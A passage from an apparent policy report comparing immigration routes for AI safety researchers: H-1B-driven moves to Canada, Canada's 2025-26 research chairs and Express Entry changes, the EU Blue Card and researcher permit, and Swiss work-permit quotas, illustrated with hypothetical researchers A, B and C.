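| January 2021 to September 2024 | 45 | 18,817 | 418 |

The rate was about 5 percent higher under Biden, so Hemmadi is right that the flow did not depend on Trump being in office. Immigration lawyers told him people were leaving because of the H-1B lottery and the green-card queue, which both presidents left in place.

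The monthly approval rate varied during Trump's term. Of the 6,027 US residents approved by September 2018, 446 were US citizens. The other 5,581 amount to about 349 a month. If the two sets of figures are comparable, IRCC approved about 426 a month from October 2018 to December 2020, even though approvals fell sharply during the first Covid lockdown. So the rate in 2019 may well have been higher than the Biden average. Some of the early increase probably came simply from employers learning that the programme existed.

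Some of the people approved may never have come. The gap between approvals and arrivals is probably smaller than it was for the 2023 open work permit, because everyone in these figures had a job waiting or an employer arranging the move. The open work permit brought in only 1,625 people.

Audrea Golding, an immigration lawyer in California, told Hemmadi that when workers don't win an H-1B, their employers often try to move them to Canada, mainly to keep them in the same time zone. Some of the 35,893 therefore kept the same employer when they moved to Canada.

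### Did American restrictions cause the movement?

Microsoft was unusually direct about why it opened a Vancouver centre in 2007. According to Wahba, it said the centre would let it keep recruiting and retaining skilled people "affected by the immigration issues in the U.S." It added an engineering hub there seven years later, and Amazon, Facebook and Salesforce also opened offices in the city. But companies have other reasons to expand in Canada, including government incentives and a weak Canadian dollar, so the new offices alone don't show how much the visa rules contributed.

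Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to isolate that contribution in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). She combined US visa records with government data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. In 2004 the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visa more than those that didn't. Glennon compared how the two groups' employment abroad changed after the cut. She also used the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries, in which some companies lost more applications than others by chance.

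Companies that lost access to visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimates that multinationals added about 0.4 foreign employees for every visa they were refused, and that the most globalized companies added about 0.9. Wahba cites a 2020 analysis, probably an earlier version of Glennon's paper, that found hiring at employers' international offices rose 27 percent.

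The lottery makes this strong evidence that the visa limits caused the hiring, since there is no other reason for companies that lost to have expanded abroad faster than those that won. However, Glennon counted jobs rather than migrants, so a new job in Vancouver could have gone to the engineer who lost the lottery, someone arriving from another country or a Canadian already living there.

In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (2023), Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo looked at migration more directly by studying the rise in H-1B denials after Trump's 2017 "Buy American, Hire American" order. Wahba puts the denial rate at 15 percent after the order, up from 4 percent two years earlier. Brinatti and Guo combined American visa data with Canadian immigration records and compared groups of skilled workers, defined by nationality and occupation, that were more or less exposed to the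 denials.

They found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the denial rate increased applications to Canada by about 30 percent. They estimated that skilled workers' applications in 2018 were about 31 percent higher than they would have been without the American change. Wahba's figures imply a similar increase, since an 11-point rise would mean about 33 percent more applications.

However, Canada launched the Global Skills Strategy at almost the same time. The strategy particularly helped computer specialists, who were also among the people most exposed to H-1B denials, so some of the extra applications could have come from people attracted by faster Canadian permits. Comparing nationalities within the same occupation helps to separate the effect of faster permits from that of the denials, because the Canadian programme was open to all nationalities while dependence on the H-1B varied a lot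 between them.

These findings may be compatible with Hemmadi's conclusion that there was no Trump bump. His data begin in June 2017, when the strategy opened and Trump had already signed his order, so they can't show whether fewer skilled workers were leaving the US for Canada in 2015 or 2016. If the flow jumped in 2017 and 2018 and then stayed high, Brinatti and Guo would find an increase, and Hemmadi would find little difference between the two presidents. They also measured different things, since an application to Canada could be for something other than a fast work permit.

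The flow to Canada stayed high after 2021 even though H-1B denial rates fell again under Biden, which suggests that denials were not the only cause. The H-1B lottery and the green-card queue are the most likely explanation, and American companies that had opened Canadian offices during the Trump years had good reason to keep using them. The Canadian programme had also become better known. The available data don't show how much each cause contributed.

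The data also end a year before Trump announced the US$100,000 H-1B fee in September 2025. The fee probably made Canada more attractive to employers, though cuts to Canada's national admission targets may have made it less so.

### Where AI researchers fit in

None of this evidence identifies AI researchers, let alone safety researchers. The published Global Skills Strategy figures divide people by residence and citizenship. Glennon studied multinational companies when hardly any organization employed people to work on AI safety. Brinatti and Guo's occupational groups are far too broad to isolate a field this small.

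The studies still help show who is likely to benefit. A multinational can respond to a refused visa by hiring in a country where it already has an office, so a safety researcher at a large AI company may have an option that one at a small Californian nonprofit doesn't. The nonprofit could let its researcher work remotely from Toronto, but it would need a Canadian employer to sponsor the permit.

A transferred researcher may also find fewer people to work with. Kevin Bryan, who teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, told Wahba that "you don't really see much of a domestic ecosystem" growing out of American companies' Canadian back offices. A safety researcher who moved to one of these offices would keep their salary and colleagues, but would need a new permit to join a Canadian nonprofit and might not find one that was hiring.

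## Canada's measures for university researchers since 2025

Since late 2025 the Canadian government has paid universities to recruit researchers from abroad and made it easier for some of those already in Canada to stay. Over the same period it has cut immigration overall. The new measures are most useful to people who have just finished a PhD and have a university offer.

### The C$1.7 billion recruitment plan

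The federal budget of 4 November 2025 announced C$1.7 billion over 12 years to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, including returning Canadians, who need no visa. The plan is called the Canada Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative. Mondaq's *The Federal Government Is "Doubling Down" On Attracting Researchers* describes its four parts.

| Part | Budget | Meant for | Awards by late November 2026 |
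| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research Chairs | C$1 billion over 12 years | About 100 leading professors and their teams | 64 |
| Emerging Leaders | C$120 million over 12 years | Early-career researchers | Funding for 63 |
| Research Training Awards | C$133.6 million | 600 doctoral students and 400 postdocs | 659 offered |
| Research Infrastructure Fund | C$400 million over six years | Laboratories and equipment for the recruits | Not a count of people |

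Researchers can't apply for a chair themselves. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, advises them to contact universities, which submit the applications. In the first round, universities submitted 192 applications for chairs and 175 for Emerging Leaders, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026). About a third of each succeeded. The second round closed on 29 June 2026. Anyone who starts looking for a university now would need a third round, and the first two may use up most of the chairs.

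The 786 awards in the table are approvals, and many of the researchers have not come to Canada yet. The first chairs start in July 2027, according to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*, although the original timetable had the first awards starting in September 2026. The Emerging Leaders announced in August 2026 had not yet been recruited. The government was giving universities the money to recruit 63 of them over the following year (Government of Canada, 2026).

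### Who got the first chairs

Sixty of the chairs come with either C$500,000 or C$1 million a year for eight years, and four "distinguished" chairs come with C$1.5 million a year. The government's total of C$504 million implies that about 54 of the 60 get C$1 million a year.

*Canada poaches Harvard, MIT scholars with $504M in government funding* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that 48 of the 64 recruits come from American institutions. The other 16 come from 12 countries, including the UK, so at most five are from there. At least two come from the UK: Tomislav Friščić, a chemist returning to McGill from the University of Birmingham (McGill University, 2026), and one of the two recruits in the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo welcomes inaugural Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs* (2026).

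Only five of the 64 chair titles mention AI, and none mentions AI safety. Most of the five are about using AI for something else, such as making semiconductors or studying nature. The chairholder whose work is closest to AI governance may be Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar moving to McGill from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. McGill says his research on large technology platforms contributes to "transparent AI governance". Titles are only a rough guide to what chairholders research, but a program with a substantial AI safety component would probably have at least one title that mentioned it. About 31 of the chair applications, or 16 percent, were mainly in advanced digital technologies, the priority area that includes AI, so the absence of AI safety titles isn't simply due to a lack of digital proposals.

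There is even less information on the 659 training awards. Their recipients are citizens of 72 countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly announces major milestone with Phase 1 results* (2026), but citizenship doesn't show where they lived before the award. An Indian citizen finishing a PhD at Stanford would count under India. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the recipients work on AI.

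Canada funds many more AI professors through a separate, older programme, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. In May 2026 it supported 143 professors, all affiliated with the national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto (CIFAR (2026)). Their research areas include "safe and trustworthy AI". The programme pays to keep professors as well as to attract them, so 143 isn't the number who moved to Canada.

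The recruits' stated reasons for leaving the US also have little to do with visas. Chloé Arson, an engineer moving from Cornell to McGill, told University Affairs that there was no large-scale American funding for projects like hers. Daniel Kreiss, who is leaving the University of North Carolina for the University of British Columbia (UBC), talked about the politicization of science. The recruits are established professors, many of whom could presumably have stayed in the US indefinitely. The chairs therefore show that Canada can use large grants to attract senior academics, but they provide little evidence about researchers who cannot get visas.

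The plan seems to have increased the number of senior researchers moving. By December 2025, only a handful of prominent professors had moved from the US to Canada since the Trump administration's crackdown on universities began, according to *Canadian universities aim to attract top global scholars with funding boost* (Wa Lone, 2025).

### How Express Entry ranks candidates

A chair or fellowship provides a job or an income, but not permanent residence. Most skilled workers outside Quebec apply for that through Express Entry. IRCC's *Temporary public policy to remove barriers to permanent residence for researchers* (2026) describes how that system works.

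A candidate first has to qualify for a federal programme. The Canadian Experience Class requires at least a year of skilled work in Canada in the last three years. The Federal Skilled Worker Class requires a continuous year of skilled work, which can be abroad, in the last ten years. Both have language requirements.

Next, the candidate creates an online profile and gets a score under the Comprehensive Ranking System, based mainly on age, education, language ability and work experience. In each round, IRCC invites the candidates with the highest scores to apply for permanent residence. The lowest successful score varies with how many people IRCC invites and who else is in the pool.

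Some rounds are open only to people in a particular category, who compete only with each other. In February 2026 IRCC announced a category for researchers with Canadian work experience. It requires at least 12 months of full-time work in Canada in an eligible academic job within the last three years. A postdoc whose score is too low for a general round could still be invited in a round for this category.

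### The change of 18 November 2026

Canadian immigration regulations define work as an activity done for wages or commission, but universities often pay researchers with stipends, grants or scholarships. Under the original rules, a postdoc without a salary therefore gained no experience that counted towards permanent residence, even if a salaried colleague doing the same job in the same laboratory did.

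IRCC closed much of this gap on 18 November 2026. Work as a university professor or lecturer now counts even if the pay is a stipend, grant, bursary or scholarship, as long as it comes from a Canadian entity (IRCC's *Express Entry updates make it easier for top researchers to continue contributing* (2026)). This work counts towards the two federal programmes as well as the ranking score. The category is for postdoctoral researchers, among others, according to IRCC's notice.

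On the same day, IRCC removed teaching and research assistants from the researcher category, saying it wanted to focus on more senior academic roles. This could significantly affect junior AI researchers, since those without a PhD who run experiments in a professor's laboratory may well be employed as research assistants. Assistants had access to the category for only about nine months, but they can still enter other Express Entry rounds if they qualify.

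The change doesn't help **C**, the independent researcher living on a grant. C isn't a university professor or lecturer, so C's grant-funded work still doesn't count, even if the funder is Canadian. **A**, the engineer at a small nonprofit, isn't in that category either, but earns a wage and can compete in other rounds.

### B's path to permanent residence

Suppose B starts a two-year postdoc at the University of Toronto in February 2027, paid by a Canadian fellowship. As a postdoc, B gets a work permit without a labour market test.

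In February 2028 B reaches 12 months of Canadian experience and, with a good enough language test score, can enter the pool through the Canadian Experience Class. B then has to wait for a suitable round, score high enough to be invited, apply for permanent residence and wait for a decision. If this takes less than a year, B becomes a permanent resident before the postdoc ends and can join A's nonprofit or live on a grant, as C does.

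There are several ways this could go wrong:

- **The contract is too short.** On a one-year postdoc, B would only reach the 12 months as the job ended. The experience would stay within the three-year window for about another two years, but B would need a new permit to keep working in Canada.
- **The money comes from abroad.** If an American foundation paid B a stipend directly, the new rule wouldn't cover it. If the foundation gave the money to the university and the university paid B, it probably would. This matters in AI safety because many of the field's funders are in the US or UK.
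- **The university classifies the job differently.** B should check before signing that the post doesn't count as a research assistantship.
- **B wants to live in Montreal.** Quebec selects its own skilled immigrants, so B would need to use the province's system instead of Express Entry.
- **The rules change again.** IRCC made the November change through a temporary public policy, without amending the underlying regulations, so B can't be sure it will still apply in 2028.

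B could enter the pool earlier through the Federal Skilled Worker Class if B already had a year of paid skilled work in another country. But B wouldn't be eligible for the researcher rounds until after a year in Canada.

### Complaints about visa delays

In August 2026 the Toronto Star reported that researchers whom Canada had recruited were facing long security checks and had no immigration route of their own. Zerai (2026) summarizes the article in *Mario Bellissimo Featured in the Toronto Star*, written for the law firm of Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer whom the article quotes. Bellissimo accepted that fields such as AI and cybersecurity raise real security concerns but objected to leaving applications unresolved for long periods. He suggested a dedicated process for these recruits, shared between IRCC, the border agency and the intelligence service, and perhaps a reserved share of permanent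 residence places.

Campbell (2026), in *Canada Invests In Top Global Researchers But Visa Delays Persist*, similarly complains that universities had made offers quickly but government screening and processing could delay recruits. However, neither the universities nor the government seems to have published how many funded recruits are waiting, or for how long. The complaints also came before the government named the first chairs on 27 August, so we can't use them to estimate how many of those 64 will arrive on time.

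There is somewhat better evidence that security screening is a problem for foreign researchers in general. Policy Options (2026) reports that a group of foreign graduate students was taking the immigration department to court over stalled applications. A petition about screening delays gathered more than 10,000 signatures within ten days of its launch in March 2026. Any Canadian citizen or resident could sign it, so the signatures are evidence of anger about the delays but don't show how many people were delayed.

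AI safety researchers probably have reason to take the risk of delay seriously. Research on whether models can help with cyberattacks, for example, falls into two of the fields that Bellissimo listed as sensitive. A postdoc due to start in two months has no time to spare, unlike a chair who doesn't start until July 2027.

The government says recruits can use the existing immigration programmes. Wa Lone reports in *Canada's foreign student restrictions test Carney's push to attract research talent* that Hans Parmar, a spokesperson for one of the federal research councils, said these include faster routes to permanent residence for some highly skilled workers.

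### Recruiting researchers while cutting immigration

On 5 November 2026, less than two weeks before it changed the researcher category, the government published its immigration targets for 2027 to 2029. IRCC's *Supplementary Information for the 2027-2029 Immigration Levels Plan* (2026) gives annual targets of 380,000 new permanent residents and 370,000 new temporary residents. The temporary resident target covers foreign workers and students of all kinds, and MLT Aikins breaks it down into 220,000 workers and 150,000 students.

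These numbers continue a steep reduction in temporary immigration. The target for new temporary residents fell from 673,650 in 2025 to 385,000 in 2026, according to EY's *Canada's 2025 budget and immigration levels plan*. The government cited pressure on housing, infrastructure and public services.

The overall target for permanent residents is stable, but Canada has cut the 2027 target for federal high-skilled workers, the category that matters most to B, from 111,000 in the previous year's plan to 100,000. Most of these workers come through Express Entry, and the places include their spouses and children. The researcher category can move B up the queue without adding places.

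Recruiting researchers is compatible with cutting the total number of new temporary residents and choosing them more selectively. A thousand researchers would be less than 0.3 percent of a single year's new temporary residents, and the government plans to recruit them over several years. They add very little to the demand for housing, and the government hopes they will greatly benefit Canadian research.

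Researchers still depend on the same department as everyone else. IRCC has to find savings of 15 percent over three years, partly by reducing staff, according to EY, and this is unlikely to make screening faster. The restrictions may also deter people they barely affect. Canada exempted graduate students from some of its limits in 2026, but Joseph Wong, a vice-president at the University of Toronto, told Wa Lone that the caps had "really tarnished Canada's brand". He said the challenge on his latest recruiting trip to India was convincing prospective students that the door was open.

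The financial damage from losing foreign students is less relevant to AI research. Humber Polytechnic faces a C$40 million shortfall as a result, but 54 of the 64 new chairs are going to Canada's 15 leading research universities. Those universities may have lost income too, though the clearest cuts so far have been at colleges.

The targets affect new arrivals more than people already in Canada. Work permit extensions don't count towards the 370,000, so B wouldn't compete with newcomers when renewing. B's first permit would count towards the International Mobility Program's target of 170,000 workers a year, and A's Global Talent Stream permit would count towards the Temporary Foreign Worker Program's target of 50,000.

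B would have little certainty about permanent residence when accepting the job. The government removed Express Entry points for job offers in 2025, but IRCC announced in November 2026 that candidates with qualifying job offers will receive them. Research assistants gained and lost a category within a year, and H-1B holders are still waiting for the pathway promised in 2025. The immigration targets for 2028, when B would enter the pool, are also provisional. The government has until 1 November 2027 to confirm or change them, and B would have been in Toronto for nearly nine months by then.

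## The EU Blue Card and the EU researcher permit

Each EU member state decides whom to admit and issues its own work permits, but most follow common rules for two permits that AI researchers can use. The EU Blue Card is a residence and work permit for highly qualified employees from outside the EU. The EU researcher permit is for people who come to carry out a research project. Denmark and Ireland take part in neither scheme, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a separate system.

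EU law calls anyone who is not an EU citizen a third-country national, which has included British citizens since Brexit. An Italian engineer who loses the H-1B lottery can take a job in Paris without a permit, but an Indian or British engineer needs one.

### What a Blue Card applicant needs

The Blue Card rules come from EU Directive 2021/1883, which member states had to write into national law by November 2023. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)378* (2021) reproduces its articles. An applicant needs a work contract or binding job offer for at least six months of highly qualified employment. The usual qualification is a relevant degree that took at least three years.

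Some engineers can qualify without a degree. According to the preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), three years of relevant professional experience can replace a degree for IT professionals and IT managers. For other occupations, each state may choose to accept five years of experience. An engineer without a degree who has spent three years testing AI models could therefore qualify, while a policy analyst without a degree would have to find a state that accepts experience in that field.

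The salary must also reach a threshold, which each state sets at between 1 and 1.6 times its average gross salary. A state may set a lower threshold for shortage occupations and for people who graduated in the past three years, but never below the average salary. The threshold rules out many part-time jobs and modest fellowships. If a card holder's pay later falls below it, the state normally has to withdraw the card or refuse to renew it, so a nonprofit that is short of money can't safely cut the holder's hours.

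A state may apply a labour market test and refuse an application if a local worker, another EU citizen or a foreigner already in its workforce could fill the job. It may also limit how many workers it admits from abroad.

The state must refuse if the employer exists mainly to bring in foreigners, and it may refuse if the employer carries out no economic activity. These rules are presumably aimed at shell companies, but a new charity with two employees and one grant should expect to have to show that it really operates.

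The authorities have up to 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 30 days if the state has a fast procedure for recognized employers and the employer is on its list. The card normally lasts at least two years, but if the contract is shorter, the card generally has to cover the contract plus three months.

### Changing jobs and countries

A Blue Card is less restrictive than an employer-specific permit, but it isn't an open work permit. During the holder's first 12 months of work, the state may require them to report any change of employer. It may also delay the change for up to 30 days while it checks the new job, and block it if the job doesn't qualify. After 12 months, the holder only has to report the change and can start work immediately. The new job must still be highly qualified work and pay enough to qualify.

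A Blue Card holder can be unemployed for a total of three months during the first two years, and six months after that, before the state may withdraw the card for unemployment. States can allow more time. Even the three-month minimum is somewhat longer than the 60 days that H-1B workers generally get.

Member states may let Blue Card holders do some self-employed work, but only alongside their main job. Where national law allows it, an engineer could take a small independent grant and do the work on evenings and weekends, but couldn't resign and live on the grant.

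The Blue Card lets its holder live and work only in the EU country that issued it. The holder can visit other participating states for up to 90 days in any 180 for business meetings, conferences and training.

After 12 months in Germany, the holder can move to a job in another EU country, such as France, but has to apply for a French Blue Card within a month of arriving. The French job must last at least six months and meet the French salary threshold. France has to let the person start work within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and normally has to decide on the application within the same period. If it refuses, Germany must take the person back. Moving this way is much easier than starting again from India, but much more restricted than the free movement EU citizens have.

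### Competing national permits

Member states can run their own permits for skilled workers alongside the Blue Card. The European Parliament's *Revision of the Blue Card directive* attributes the low use of the original Blue Card to competition from these permits and to restrictive conditions. The 2021 reform loosened the conditions but left the national permits unchanged. A Council of the EU paper on the final compromise called the improvements significant, but not the "paradigm change" that Parliament had wanted.

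The Netherlands has its own popular permit for highly skilled migrants whose employers are recognized sponsors. National permits can be faster or have lower salary requirements than the Blue Card. Their main disadvantage is that they don't carry the Blue Card's right to move to another member state. That right probably matters to a researcher in a city with only one or two suitable employers, but it may not matter to one who expects to stay in Amsterdam.

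According to the Council of the EU's *EU blue card*, the reform also stops states from putting Blue Card holders at a disadvantage. For instance, states can't charge Blue Card applicants higher fees than applicants for equivalent national permits, and must give them the national scheme's procedural protections where those are better.

### A's Blue Card in Germany

Suppose **A**, the engineer, has an offer from a small safety nonprofit in Berlin with eighteen months of funding. Germany's general Blue Card salary threshold for 2026 is €50,700 a year. A lower threshold of €45,934.20 applies to recent graduates and to shortage occupations, which include software development. Germany updates both figures every January.

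If the nonprofit offers €56,000, A clears the general threshold. An offer of €47,000 would also work, but the Federal Employment Agency would have to approve the pay and conditions. An offer of €44,000 would not be enough. Germany doesn't require the nonprofit to show that it looked for a local candidate.

The card should last about 21 months, which is the 18-month contract plus three months. If the nonprofit closes when its grant ends, A has three months to find another qualifying job. By then A will have worked for more than a year, so a new employer can hire A without waiting for the immigration office to check the job.

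Germany also offers Blue Card holders a quick route to permanent residence. Those with basic German can get it after 27 months of qualifying work and pension contributions, and those with intermediate German can get it after 21 months. If A reaches the intermediate level, three more months of work after the first contract would be enough.

This is more predictable than Canada's Express Entry because A doesn't compete with other candidates, but A has to learn German while working in a field that mostly uses English.

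### How the researcher permit works

The researcher permit comes from *Directive (EU) 2016/801 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An applicant must present a hosting agreement with a research organization or, where national law provides for it, a contract. Under a hosting agreement, the organization agrees to host the researcher for a particular project, and the researcher agrees to try to complete it. The organization must first confirm that the project is sound, the money is available and the researcher is qualified. Researchers generally need a doctorate or a degree that qualifies them for a doctoral programme.

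The host can be public or private, according to *Conditions of entry and residence of third-country nationals*, Maynooth University's slides on the directive. The applicant also needs health insurance and enough money to live on. There is no minimum salary tied to the national average, and a grant or fellowship can count as means of support.

Some states require research organizations to get official approval before they can host researchers. This is easy for a university, which has probably hosted many foreign researchers already. A private nonprofit may have to prove that research is its main activity. If A's employer can prove this, A might be able to choose between the Blue Card and the researcher permit.

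| | Blue Card | Researcher permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | Job of at least six months | Hosting agreement or contract with a research organization |
| Minimum pay | At least the state's average gross salary | Enough to live on |
| Labour market test | Optional for the state | Not a condition of the hosting agreement |
| Working in another member state | New card needed, usually after 12 months | Research stays possible from the start |
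| Time to look for work afterwards | Three months in total, or six after two years | At least nine months after completing the research |

The researcher permit is also more useful than the Blue Card for collaboration between countries. A researcher with a permit from one participating state can generally spend up to 180 days in any 360-day period doing research at an organization in another. The other state may require advance notice, or an application for longer stays. A Blue Card holder can attend a conference in another state but normally can't join a laboratory there for four months.

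### Why the researcher permit suits B

**B** has just finished a PhD and has a postdoctoral offer. A full-time postdoc on the German public-sector pay scale would usually earn enough for a Blue Card, but a stipend or part-time contract may well pay too little. B can accept either of those on a researcher permit, as long as the income covers living costs.

The larger benefit is that researchers who complete their project can stay for at least nine months after the postdoc ends to look for a job or set up a business, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. In a field with few employers and long hiring rounds, the extra six months could easily decide whether someone can stay. B could also use the time to found a safety organization, which a Blue Card holder normally can't do as a main occupation.

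The nine months are for people who have completed their research. If the host runs out of money halfway through the project, the hosting agreement may end and B could have to find a new host quickly. B also needs savings, because the state can ask for proof of insurance and enough money during the nine-month search.

The directives treat the Blue Card and the researcher permit as alternatives, so nobody applies for both at once. Researchers who are legally resident in the EU may apply to switch to a Blue Card later, after finding an ordinary job.

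Their years as researchers can count towards EU long-term resident status, a form of permanent residence that normally requires five years of residence. Suppose B spends two years as a postdoc in Munich, one year at a company there on a Blue Card, and then two years on a Blue Card in Paris. B could add these years together and apply in France, because B spent the last two there. Staying in Germany would probably lead to permanent residence sooner.

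### What remains for C

**C**, the independent researcher living on a grant, can't get a Blue Card without an employer. The researcher permit is more promising, because a hosting agreement doesn't have to make C an employee. C could keep the grant as income and ask a university group or a research nonprofit to host the project.

This is an advantage over Canada's Global Talent Stream, which requires the employer to direct the work and pay wages. C would still have to persuade an organization to take responsibility for the project. Member states may also require the host to promise to repay public costs if a researcher stays on illegally. The host's liability can last up to six months after the agreement ends. A professor who likes C's work may be willing to sign, but the university's legal office may want a formal affiliation, a supervisor and proof that C's funder will keep paying.

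Researchers married to a Blue Card holder may have an easier option because they can take any job or become self-employed, subject to the usual national rules. If C's partner has a Blue Card job in Berlin, C could live on a grant without finding a host. Germany also has a permit for freelancers, but C would have to convince the authorities that grant-funded research is a viable freelance occupation.

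### How many people get a Blue Card

Eurostat's *Residence permits* counts a record 89,037 Blue Cards issued in 2023, a figure Eurostat later revised to 89,055. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*, a summary of the agency's December 2025 release, gives 78,096 for 2024.

| Year | All participating states | Germany | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 89,037 | 69,353 | 19,684 |
| 2024 | 78,096 | 56,252 | 21,844 |

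Germany issued 72 percent of EU Blue Cards in 2024, down from 78 percent in 2023. The Local's *Why does Germany issue by far the most EU Blue Cards* (2025) also reports the 2023 share. The 85.8 percent in Eurostat's text doesn't match Eurostat's figures.

Germany accounted for the whole fall in 2024. The other states together issued about 2,200 more cards than the year before, an increase of 11 percent. Eurostat thinks the revision of the directive probably explains the fall, although the EU revised it to make the card more attractive. Eurostat also began to collect the data under the new legal framework with the 2024 figures, so part of the change may be statistical. Part of the fall was among Russians, who received about 9,500 cards in 2023 and about 6,700 in 2024, according to Delpero (2026), in *Which nationalities get the most EU Blue Cards*.

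Sweden issued 62 Blue Cards in 2024, Portugal 16 and Cyprus none. Skilled foreigners in these countries mostly use other permits, so a low number of Blue Cards doesn't necessarily mean that a country admits few skilled workers.

All these figures are approvals across every highly qualified occupation, and they include people who didn't move that year. An Indian student who graduates in Munich and takes a job there can switch to a Blue Card without leaving the city, and would count the same as an engineer arriving from California.

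In 2024, 1,884 Americans received Blue Cards, 2.4 percent of the total, and Delpero reports that just over 1,200 British citizens did. These figures are based on citizenship, like those for Canada's training awards, so they do not show where recipients last worked or whether talent is leaving the US and UK.

Americans don't need a visa to work in the US, and British citizens don't need one to work in the UK. An American in these figures might have failed to get a British visa. Researchers who could not get US visas are more likely to be among the 16,268 Indians or the 4,550 Chinese who received Blue Cards.

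There is even less information on the researcher permit. EU countries issued 475,138 authorizations in 2024 for study, research and related activities, including 21,694 to Americans. This total also includes trainees, volunteers, school pupils and au pairs. Most recipients were probably students, so we can't use the total to estimate how many postdocs came to Europe, let alone how many worked on AI.

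Eurostat's *First residence permits issued in EU up by 10% in 2025* (2026) reports that EU countries issued 1.3 million first permits for employment in 2025, 16.1 percent more than in 2024. That figure covers jobs at every skill level and does not show Blue Cards separately. States had until 18 November 2026 to send Eurostat their Blue Card data for 2025. Eurostat published the 2024 Blue Card figures in mid-December, so a 2025 total may follow at about the same time of year.

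States now have to report Blue Cards by occupation, economic sector and size of employer where they have that information. These figures could eventually show whether small organizations like A's nonprofit manage to use the card or whether it mainly serves large companies.

### Choose Europe and other recruitment offers

In May 2025, after the Trump administration had cut research funding and put pressure on American universities, the European Commission launched Choose Europe, a campaign to attract scientists. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027. The package included long grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of academic research. It also doubled the extra start-up money that grant winners who move to Europe can request, to a maximum of €2 million. A €22.5 million pilot supports institutions that recruit postdocs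 and offer them longer-term prospects.

The €500 million can't be converted directly into a number of people hired, because researchers already in Europe also compete for ERC grants and winners spend much of the money on staff and equipment. It would pay for 200 grants of €2.5 million, a typical maximum for a senior ERC grant before extras. Even if newcomers won every grant, the money would fund only 200 research leaders and the people they hired. The extra start-up money is a better indicator of movement because only researchers who relocate can receive it.

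Participants in some national schemes are easier to count. In 2025 the Austrian Academy of Sciences awarded 25 fellowships to researchers from American institutions, worth €500,000 each over four years. In France, Aix-Marseille University received nearly 300 applications for a programme aimed at scientists in the US. In June 2025 it presented the first eight researchers, whose recruitment was not yet complete. As with Canada's H-1B permit, many more people applied than moved, although here the main limit was the number of funded places.

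These offers cover all of science, and none is specifically for AI safety. They can help B by creating more postdoctoral jobs with established professors. They do very little for A, since A's nonprofit is unlikely to win an ERC grant. C could in principle apply for an academic grant, but would need a host institution and a much stronger publication record than many independent researchers have.

In January 2026, the Commission published an EU visa strategy that, together with a recommendation on attracting talent, urges member states to make procedures simpler and faster for researchers, students, skilled workers and start-up founders. The recommendation isn't binding and member states still issue the permits, so slow immigration offices will only become faster if national or local authorities act on it.

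Binding changes to the Blue Card would probably take years, so someone with a job offer for next spring will have to use the current rules. Directive 2021/1883 required the Commission to report by 18 November 2026 on how the Blue Card is working, especially its salary threshold, and to propose any amendments it considers necessary. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on them. The last Blue Card reform took from 2016 to 2021, and states had another two years to put it into national law.

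## Switzerland's quotas for workers from outside Europe

Switzerland is outside the EU and does not issue Blue Cards. It shares free movement with the EU and the other countries in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway, so their citizens can take a Swiss job whatever their qualifications. Swiss officials call everyone else, including British citizens since 2021, third-country nationals. Most third-country nationals need a permit from an annual quota.

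Workers from outside Europe who hold a permit from an EU country still need a Swiss permit to take a job in Switzerland. An Indian engineer with a Blue Card in Munich has to meet the same conditions as one applying from Delhi, according to the Swiss federal government's *Non EU/EFTA nationals*. Once the engineer has been an EU resident for at least 12 months, the German employer can send them to Switzerland for up to 90 days in a calendar year.

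### What the employer has to show

The employer applies for the permit and must show that the hire meets conditions listed by the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM). The hardest condition for a small research group is probably the priority rule, Switzerland's labour market test. The employer must show that it made a genuine effort but could not find anyone who already has the right to work in Switzerland or is a citizen of an EU or EFTA country. It has to register the vacancy with the regional employment centre, advertise it on the European job network EURES and search wherever its field normally recruits. SEM suggests enclosing a list of the rejected candidates and the qualifications they lacked.

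The employer should contact third-country nationals only after this search has failed, which is a problem if it designed the post around one of them. The State Secretariat for Migration's handbook, *Weisungen und Erläuterungen Ausländerbereich* (2013, updated June 2024), tells officials not to accept a search carried out as a formality. Employers also can't shut out local candidates by demanding expertise that has little to do with the job.

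For occupations with a marked shortage of workers, the handbook lets the canton (the regional government) accept a plausible explanation of the shortage instead of proof of a search. The list of these occupations includes software developers, systems analysts, mathematicians, natural scientists and university teachers, so it probably covers most technical AI safety jobs. A canton can still ask for job advertisements if it has doubts. Policy analysts and lawyers aren't on the list, so an institute that wanted to hire an Indian expert on AI legislation would have to search Switzerland and the rest of Europe first.

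Applicants generally need a degree and several years of professional experience, whereas a degree is usually enough for the Blue Card. For longer stays, officials also consider language skills, age and how well the person is likely to integrate. There is no national salary threshold, but pay must match what is usual for the job, industry and region, which in Zurich is high by European standards. The employer must also explain why the hire is in Switzerland's overall economic interest, which is easier for a business than for a charity.

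### Who decides

For a job of more than four months, the application goes through two levels of government. The Swiss federal government's *Procedure* describes the steps:

1. The employer sends the application to the canton's employment or immigration office, with a signed contract that takes effect only if the authorities grant the permit.
2. The canton makes a preliminary decision. If it approves, it passes the file to SEM.
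3. SEM checks the application against the national criteria and charges the employer a fee.
4. If SEM approves, the canton authorizes the Swiss embassy or consulate to issue a visa.
5. The worker enters Switzerland, registers within 14 days and can then start work.

The whole process generally takes six to eight weeks, compared with about four for Canada's Global Talent Stream. It can take longer if the employer has never applied before, as is likely with a young safety organization.

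### Short-stay and residence permits

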